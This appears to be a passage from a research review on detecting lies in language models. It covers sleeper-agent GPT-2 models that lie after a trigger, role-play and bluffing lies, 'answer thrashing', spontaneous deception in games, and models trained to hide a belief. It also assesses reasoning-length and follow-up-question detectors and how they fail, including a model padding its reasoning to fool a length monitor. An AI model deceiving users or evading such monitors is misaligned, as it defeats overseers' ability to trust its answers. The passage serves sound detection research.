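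The measure is called residual rank. At each layer, the activity forms a matrix H with one row per token. A standard calculation breaks this matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which reflects how much of the activity lies along it. With the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on in order from the largest, residual rank is

RR(H, k) = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ_k)/(sum of all σ), with k = 8

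The score is the share of the total that the eight main directions don't account for, averaged over the layers. A score of 0.16 means that they account for 84 percent. Nyoma interprets a high score as a sign of competing structure in the activity.

In the smaller GPT-2 (117 million parameters), residual rank was 0.165 when the sleeper lied and 0.077 when the naive liar did, a ratio of 2.15. In the larger one (345 million), the values were 0.178 and 0.078, a ratio of 2.29. The sleeper's truthful answers scored 0.076 and 0.082, almost the same as the naive liar's false ones. Nyoma concludes that the extra rank reflects a conflict with known facts. GPT-2 had no honesty training, so any such conflict must have been between the true and false answers it had learned.

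Nyoma then tested three instruction-tuned models without training them to lie. Nyoma gave each model a role-play prompt with a story in which a certain fact was wrong and an instruction to stay in character. The comparison includes only facts that the model stated correctly when asked plainly but falsely in the role-play.

| Model | Honest answer | Lie | Ratio | Facts on which the lie scored higher |
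|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.160 | 0.227 | 1.41 | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | 1.41 | 40 of 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.300 | 2.58 | 34 of 34 |

Genuine mistakes scored between honest answers and lies in the larger Qwen model (0.227) and in Phi-3 (0.198). In the smallest model, mistakes also scored higher than honest answers (0.208 compared with 0.176) when the two came from different questions. Residual rank therefore partly reflects uncertainty there, as Nyoma acknowledges.

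In another test, the model had to come up with the false answer itself. It played a bluffing game in which it had to make the user believe something false, while the control asked it to help a teammate. Qwen2.5-7B lied on 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3 on 11, and every lie scored higher than the truthful answer to the same question. Adding an instruction to make the lie sound natural raised the scores, but it also made the prompt longer.

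### Why the signature may not be conflict

Residual rank depends on the length of the prompt. A matrix with eight rows has at most eight non-zero singular values, so its residual rank is zero, and each further token can add another. In the extreme case where all the singular values are equal, ten tokens give a score of 0.20 and twelve give 0.33. The sleeper lied after a trigger that was absent from both its truthful prompts and the naive liar's prompts. With questions this short, the trigger alone could have raised the score. A better control would add the same trigger to the naive liar's prompts, or train a third model to answer correctly after it.

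The role-play tests have the same weakness. The honest prompts were short, direct questions, while the lie prompts included a story and instructions to stay in character. Nyoma controlled for length in Qwen2.5-1.5B by adding repeated "Note:" tokens to 20 honest prompts until they were as long as the lie prompts. The honest score rose from 0.160 to 0.179, while the lie prompts scored 0.238. All 20 lies still scored higher, but the padding closed about a quarter of the gap.

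Repeated filler is a weak match for a story because copies of the same token tend to produce similar activity and may add few new directions, while a story of equal length has many different words. The filler also had side effects. In a related test, a classifier that Nyoma trained on Qwen's activity separated Phi-3's honest answers from its lies well, but after padding with filler it got them almost exactly the wrong way round. Equally long and varied role-play with instructions to answer truthfully would be a much stronger control.

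The perfect counts across facts are weaker evidence than they seem, because every pair in each role-play test compared a plain question with the role-play. If the template raises residual rank, it will do so for 40 facts as reliably as for one. The bluffing game is better evidence because Nyoma describes its truthful and lying prompts as nearly equal in length, but they still gave the model different goals. Nyoma kept only the facts on which the model lied. Comparing these with facts that the model knew but answered truthfully during the bluff would have separated the effect of the instruction from that of the falsehood.

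The samples were small too. The GPT-2 experiments used 25 facts for training and 20 for testing, although one table reports 25 correct identifications out of 25 on supposedly new facts. The largest model had 7 billion parameters. The paper states that naive liars always scored higher than truthful sleepers, but in its figures for the larger GPT-2, naive liars scored 0.078 and truthful sleepers 0.082.

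Two of Nyoma's negative results are relevant to whether a model represents the truth while lying. The logit lens recovered the true answer from only 5 to 15 percent of GPT-2's lying runs, which gave little support to the idea that the model computes the truth and then suppresses it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma calculated the average difference in activity between lies and honest answers. Adding this difference to honest runs never produced a plausible lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it from lying runs never restored the truth. Huan and colleagues had more success with a similar method in Llama, where it raised the share of honest answers from 20 to 60 percent despite an instruction to lie. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and the details of the methods differ. But the difference Nyoma calculated may reflect the wording of the role-play more than anything that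 causes a lie.

*Rift* therefore shows that prompts for lies and prompts for truthful answers produced different patterns of activity in five small models. The comparison with the naive liar is worth repeating with matched prompts. Until that is done, the ratio of 2.1 to 2.3 can't be treated as a measurement of conflict.

### Answer thrashing

Anthropic describes behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 that looks much more like a struggle. During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers to a problem, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In the published example, it calculated the area of a triangle as 24 square centimetres but kept writing 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident", and attributed this to a demon. It then calculated 24 again but gave 48 as its final answer.

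The correct answer was 24, but the training data labelled the problem incorrectly, and the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect labels. Its researchers also traced the answer 48 to a feature (a recurring pattern of internal activity) that promoted "48" and was already active while the model processed the problem. A second tool, which describes a model's activity in words, suggested that the model had recognised a classic problem and its supposed standard answer.

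This is good evidence of competition between a computed answer and a trained one, and it shows that such competition can make reasoning longer. But nobody instructed the model to answer falsely, and it was apparently trying to give the right answer. In the triangle problem, training also favoured the false answer and reasoning led to the true one, whereas a model told to lie has a habit of telling the truth and an instruction to depart from it. The traces from liar roles that Morales and colleagues quote are also much more orderly.

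Thrashing seems rare outside training. Anthropic saw no distressed behaviour of this kind in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common there. The company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview again lists thrashing among observations that might be relevant to the model's welfare.

### Why the question of feeling stays open

A token count measures how much a model wrote, so it can't establish whether the model feels reluctant. A model told to check its answer three times would write more reasoning, though the task would be no more unpleasant. If it were told to be brief, it would write less, but whatever caused it to hesitate would still be there. Even if a model did feel reluctant, the strength of that reluctance would not have to match the length of the text in any simple way.

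Features with emotional names don't settle the question either. Anthropic found a feature for panic and anxiety that was active during thrashing, but it was also active in many long chains of reasoning where the model expressed no distress. The company estimates that the feature was active in about 0.5 percent of training episodes, not counting spurious cases. Its label comes from the kinds of text that activate it. A model needs to represent panic to write about a frightened character, and that representation can be active without anyone being afraid.

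The model's own reports might seem like more direct evidence. Anthropic interviewed three instances of Opus 4.6 before its release and asked about thrashing. One replied that if it had experiences at all, knowing the right answer but being unable to act on it could be a bad one. In other tests, the model estimated a 15 to 20 percent probability that it was conscious, but expressed doubt about where this estimate came from.

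These statements are hard to treat as observations. Language models learn from much human writing about inner conflict, and later training affects how they talk about themselves. At least one of the three instances had also seen a draft of the system card or Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discusses the model's possible moral status. The answer about thrashing is an argument from the structure of the situation, and a person could make the same argument about a machine without access to its experience. Anthropic calls the interviews an imperfect way to learn the model's perspective.

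A model's report about its internal state would be stronger evidence if it changed when researchers altered the relevant internal activity and stayed the same when they only reworded the question. That would show that the model can describe some of its own states, but not that those states feel like anything. In the lie condition, a model playing someone who always says what is false would also have to deny any reluctance it had, and claim reluctance if it had none. The experimenter could end the role before asking about the earlier lie, but the model could still read the conversation and might base its report only on that text.

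## Could the cost identify a single false answer?

Nobody has shown that the cost can identify a single false answer. Morales and colleagues compared averages over thousands of replies, and they list detecting individual false answers as untested, with or without a truthful answer to the same question for comparison. The lengths of true and false answers can overlap a great deal even when false answers are twice as long on average. And if false answers are rare, most of the answers a length test flags as false will be true.

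### From an average to one answer

Suppose the logarithm of the token count follows a normal distribution in both the truth and lie conditions, with the same standard deviation σ. If lies are r times as long as truths, the chance that a random lie is longer than a random truth is

Φ(ln r / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Researchers call this chance the AUC and use it to score lie detectors. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

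The table applies the formula to the ratios from the 2026 experiment, assuming σ is 0.5. It also shows two length cutoffs for judging an answer false. One is halfway between the two averages on the log scale, and the other is high enough that only 1 percent of truthful answers exceed it.

| Lie-to-truth ratio | Chance that a random lie is longer | Answers judged correctly, halfway cutoff | Lies caught, 1% false alarms |
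|---|---|---|---|
| 1.115 (Gemma) | 56% | 54% | 2% |
| 2.04 (GPT-OSS) | 84% | 76% | 18% |
| 3.13 (Qwen) | 95% | 87% | 48% |

Answer length is barely better than chance at telling Gemma's lies from its true answers. It separates most of Qwen's lies from most of its true answers, but a cutoff chosen to flag few true answers still misses half the lies.

These figures depend heavily on σ. If it were 1 instead of 0.5, the 84 percent for GPT-OSS would fall to 69 percent. The real distributions also aren't normal, since GPT-OSS had a tail of very long traces and Qwen's counts had two peaks. Morales and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could calculate the true figures for these 210 questions without rerunning the models.

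Whether Gemma reasoned at all may be more informative than how long it reasoned. Classifying every answer with reasoning as a lie would correctly identify 94.2 percent of the lies but only 28.4 percent of the truths, an average of 61 percent. That is still poor, though better than the 54 percent from length in the table.

### When lies are rare

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common lies are. Take a test with 80 percent sensitivity, meaning that it catches 80 percent of lies, and 80 percent specificity, meaning that it clears 80 percent of truths. Under the same assumptions, a halfway cutoff would reach this level if lies were about 2.3 times as long as truths. If 1 percent of 10,000 answers are lies:

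| | Lies | Truths |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |
| Alarms | 80 | 1,980 |

Only 80 of the 2,060 alarms are correct, or about 4 percent. In an experiment where half the answers are lies, 80 percent of the same test's alarms would be correct.

A stricter cutoff raises the share of flagged answers that are lies, but it misses more lies. With a cutoff that flags 1 percent of truthful answers and Qwen's ratio of 3.13, the test would flag 48 of the 100 lies and 99 truthful answers, so about a third of the flagged answers would be lies. With GPT-OSS's ratio, the share would be 16 percent.

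Length is better suited to detecting an instruction to lie that applies to many answers. Averaging the log token counts of ten answers to different questions divides the standard deviation by √10. The chance that ten lies average longer than ten truths is then 69 percent at Gemma's ratio and over 99.9 percent at GPT-OSS's. But this works only if the model lies throughout. If only one of the ten answers is a lie, the chance at GPT-OSS's ratio falls to about 63 percent, lower than when comparing one lie with one truth.

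### What should the answer be compared with?

A long trace may mean only that the question was hard, so a fixed cutoff could mostly separate hard questions from easy ones. A cutoff of 143 tokens, for example, might be chosen on questions where honest answers take about 100 tokens and lies about 204. If the log token count varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4, an honest answer to a harder question, which usually takes 300 tokens, would exceed this cutoff about 97 percent of the time. On an easy question where an honest answer usually takes 40 tokens, a lie would take about 82 and exceed the cutoff only 8 percent of the time.

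Honest mistakes would also cause false alarms, since Wang found that models used more tokens on wrong answers than on right answers to the same problem.

The obvious remedy is to compare the suspected answer with truthful answers to the same question. Let v be the standard deviation of log token counts between runs of one question, and m the number of truthful runs. If lying multiplies the length by the same ratio on every question, the chance that a lie stands out more than a truth does is

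Φ(ln r / (v√(2(1 + 1/m))))

The 1/m term is included because the truthful runs also vary. With GPT-OSS's ratio and v = 0.4, the chance is 81 percent with one truthful run, 85 percent with two and 89 percent with ten. The chance was 84 percent without any comparison, so comparing against a single matched answer would make the test slightly worse.

That result holds only for questions of similar difficulty. The total standard deviation of 0.5 leaves 0.3 for differences between questions, since 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². The questions people ask a chat model range from capital cities to long proofs. If their difficulty varied four times as much, with a standard deviation of 1.2, ranking answers by length alone would place a random lie above a random truth only 65 percent of the time. The figures for matched answers wouldn't change, because the question's difficulty cancels out.

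If the experimenter has a truthful answer to the same question, comparing what the two answers claim is simpler than comparing their lengths. Length could then help only to tell a lie from a mistake. A model that deceives without being told to may also give false answers when asked for truthful ones, so its supposedly truthful answers could be long as well.

Without truthful runs, a detector needs some other estimate of difficulty. Human response times are a weak estimate. Within one kind of problem, their correlation with the length of a model's reasoning averages 0.57, so they account for only about a third of the variation in length. The type of question matters too, since Gemma's lies were much longer than its truths on analytic questions but hardly longer on descriptive ones. Morales and colleagues suggest training a classifier on token counts, testing it on answers it hasn't seen, and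 taking this context into account.

### Deception without an instruction

A practical detector would have to work on models that nobody has told to lie. The most relevant evidence is the unplanned analysis in the 2026 version of Taylor and Bergen's paper. They had 18 models play games in which the model chose A or B and then wrote a message to another player, who then chose A or B. In the competitive game, Matching Pennies, the model earned 20 points if the choices matched, and the other player earned 20 if they differed. A model that had chosen A could therefore gain by claiming to have chosen B. Taylor and Bergen instructed the models to earn as many points as possible and did not mention deception.

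Each model played each version of the game 144 times. A person and GPT-4o mini separately recorded which choice the model claimed in each message, without seeing its actual choice, and a second person settled most of the disagreements. All 18 models misrepresented their choice in at least some versions. Eleven did so significantly more often when the message could still influence the other player than when that player had already chosen, which suggests many of the false messages were not random errors.

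The four models that reasoned in writing (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Magistral Small and Qwen3-30B-A3B) all used significantly more words in their reasoning when they went on to misrepresent their choice. Taylor and Bergen give the direction and significance of this difference in their text but not its size, so the result can't be converted into a detection rate.

It is also unclear what made the reasoning longer. The comparison seems to pool different versions of the game, and a competitive version may call for both more reasoning and more deception. Longer reasoning could also lead to deception by making a model more likely to discover that a false message would benefit it. Versions of Qwen and Mistral with reasoning training did misrepresent their choices more often in Matching Pennies than the versions without it. But Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning made models more honest in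 their dilemmas, so a long trace isn't evidence of deception in every task.

Reasoning may also be longer when a model has not lied. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, studied reasoning that leaves out information that influenced the answer. According to Morales and colleagues' summary, this unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning. But an answer can be true even if the reasoning is unfaithful, so a detector based on length might flag a true answer.

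Uncertainty could contribute to both unfaithfulness and length. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured unfaithfulness differently, by how far an answer depended on reasoning steps that did not support it in meaning. Answers with higher scores tended to have higher entropy, with correlations from 0.330 to 0.796 across models and datasets. The scores were not consistently related to whether the answer was correct. If hard questions make a model less certain and also make its reasoning longer, unfaithful reasoning could be longer for that reason alone.

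### How have other black-box tests done?

The follow-up test by Pacchiardi and colleagues is the best-known attempt to judge single answers from a model's output, and its history shows why early success should be treated with caution. After a suspected lie, they asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions. Some were about lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), some were factual, and some had no sensible answer. The researchers reset the conversation after each question so one reply could not affect the next. They then used logistic regression to estimate, from the 48 replies, the probability that the original answer was a lie.

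They trained the classifier on GPT-3.5, using 70 percent of a set of 1,280 lies and 1,280 truths. On new questions, it separated the two almost perfectly. It did less well as the lies became less like those in its training data:

| What the classifier had to detect | AUC |
|---|---|
| Lies under instructions it had not seen | 0.99 |
| Lies about one specified topic | 0.98 |
| Lies told to reach a goal, such as selling a product | 0.76 |
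| Wrong answers that agreed with the user's suggestion | 0.42 |

The last figure is below chance, though it rose to 0.74 when the researchers used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies. They also found that some tests would need a different cutoff from the others, and setting it requires examples already labelled as lies or truths.

The classifier partly detected an inclination to keep lying. Its scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with how likely the model was to lie in later replies. It could raise a false alarm when a prompt told the model to lie but the model had not yet done so, and it could miss a lie if the prompt told the model to be truthful from then on. Token counts from a model told to play a liar are ambiguous in the same way, because the instruction itself may add length.

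The "logprob" detector that Cooney and colleagues tested in 2026 is a version of this test. They trained a new classifier for each model and set its cutoff so that it flagged 1 percent of ordinary replies. When prompts induced the lies, the detector's median balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.85. If it also flagged 1 percent of the honest answers, it caught about 71 percent of the lies. At those rates, if one answer in a hundred were a lie, about 42 percent of the answers it flagged would be lies.

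The researchers also trained 13 models to hide something. One kind treated the user as a woman, using feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On these 13 models, the follow-up test's median balanced accuracy fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and its AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.62. The test also did poorly when the instruction to keep the gender secret came from a prompt rather than training, so the kind of lie was enough to make it fail.

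Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning stayed accurate, at 0.82. This result is partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues selected training examples whose reasoning openly stated the hidden belief. They also cite *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, where the follow-up test performed close to chance in many settings.

Asking a model to classify its own answer may be hard to outperform as a test for lies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which studied models that hold back what they know on censored topics, found it to be a strong method of lie detection. However, GPT-3.5 never admitted to a lie when Pacchiardi and colleagues asked "Did you just lie?" Anyone proposing a detector based on length should compare it with self-classification.

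### A signal that needs no reading

The main advantage of a token count is that it can remain available when a company withholds the reasoning that a judge like the one in the 2026 study would need to read. Counting also takes almost no extra work, whereas the follow-up test requires about 50 more replies for every answer it checks.

Even visible reasoning can omit what influenced an answer, and a judge that relies on the text would miss it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether models mention hints that influenced their answers. They often didn't, with large differences between model families, and they acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. Taylor and Bergen found mixed evidence on whether words such as "mislead" and "trick" were more frequent in the reasoning before a misrepresentation, after adjusting for the length of the reasoning.

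A weak signal can still be useful as a first filter. In the example where 1 percent of answers are lies, a test with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity raises the share to about 4 percent among flagged answers. A second test of the same accuracy would raise it to about 14 percent if the two tests make unrelated errors. If hard questions cause errors in both tests, the improvement will be smaller.

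The argument against is that many things besides falsehood change the length of a model's reasoning. In the test by Rodionov and colleagues, an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation more than halved GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. A software update can lengthen or shorten it. With GPT-OSS's ratio and a standard deviation of 0.5, a halfway cutoff would flag 24 percent of truthful answers. If an update made all reasoning 30 percent longer, the same cutoff would flag 43 percent. The detector therefore needs new truthful examples whenever the model or its settings change, and customers of a commercial service may not know when that happens.

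Training could also remove the difference. A developer who rewards short reasoning might make lies and truths equally brief without intending to affect lie detection. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might learn to manipulate its token count or stop writing reasoning. Such a model could also pad its truthful reasoning to match the length of its lies.
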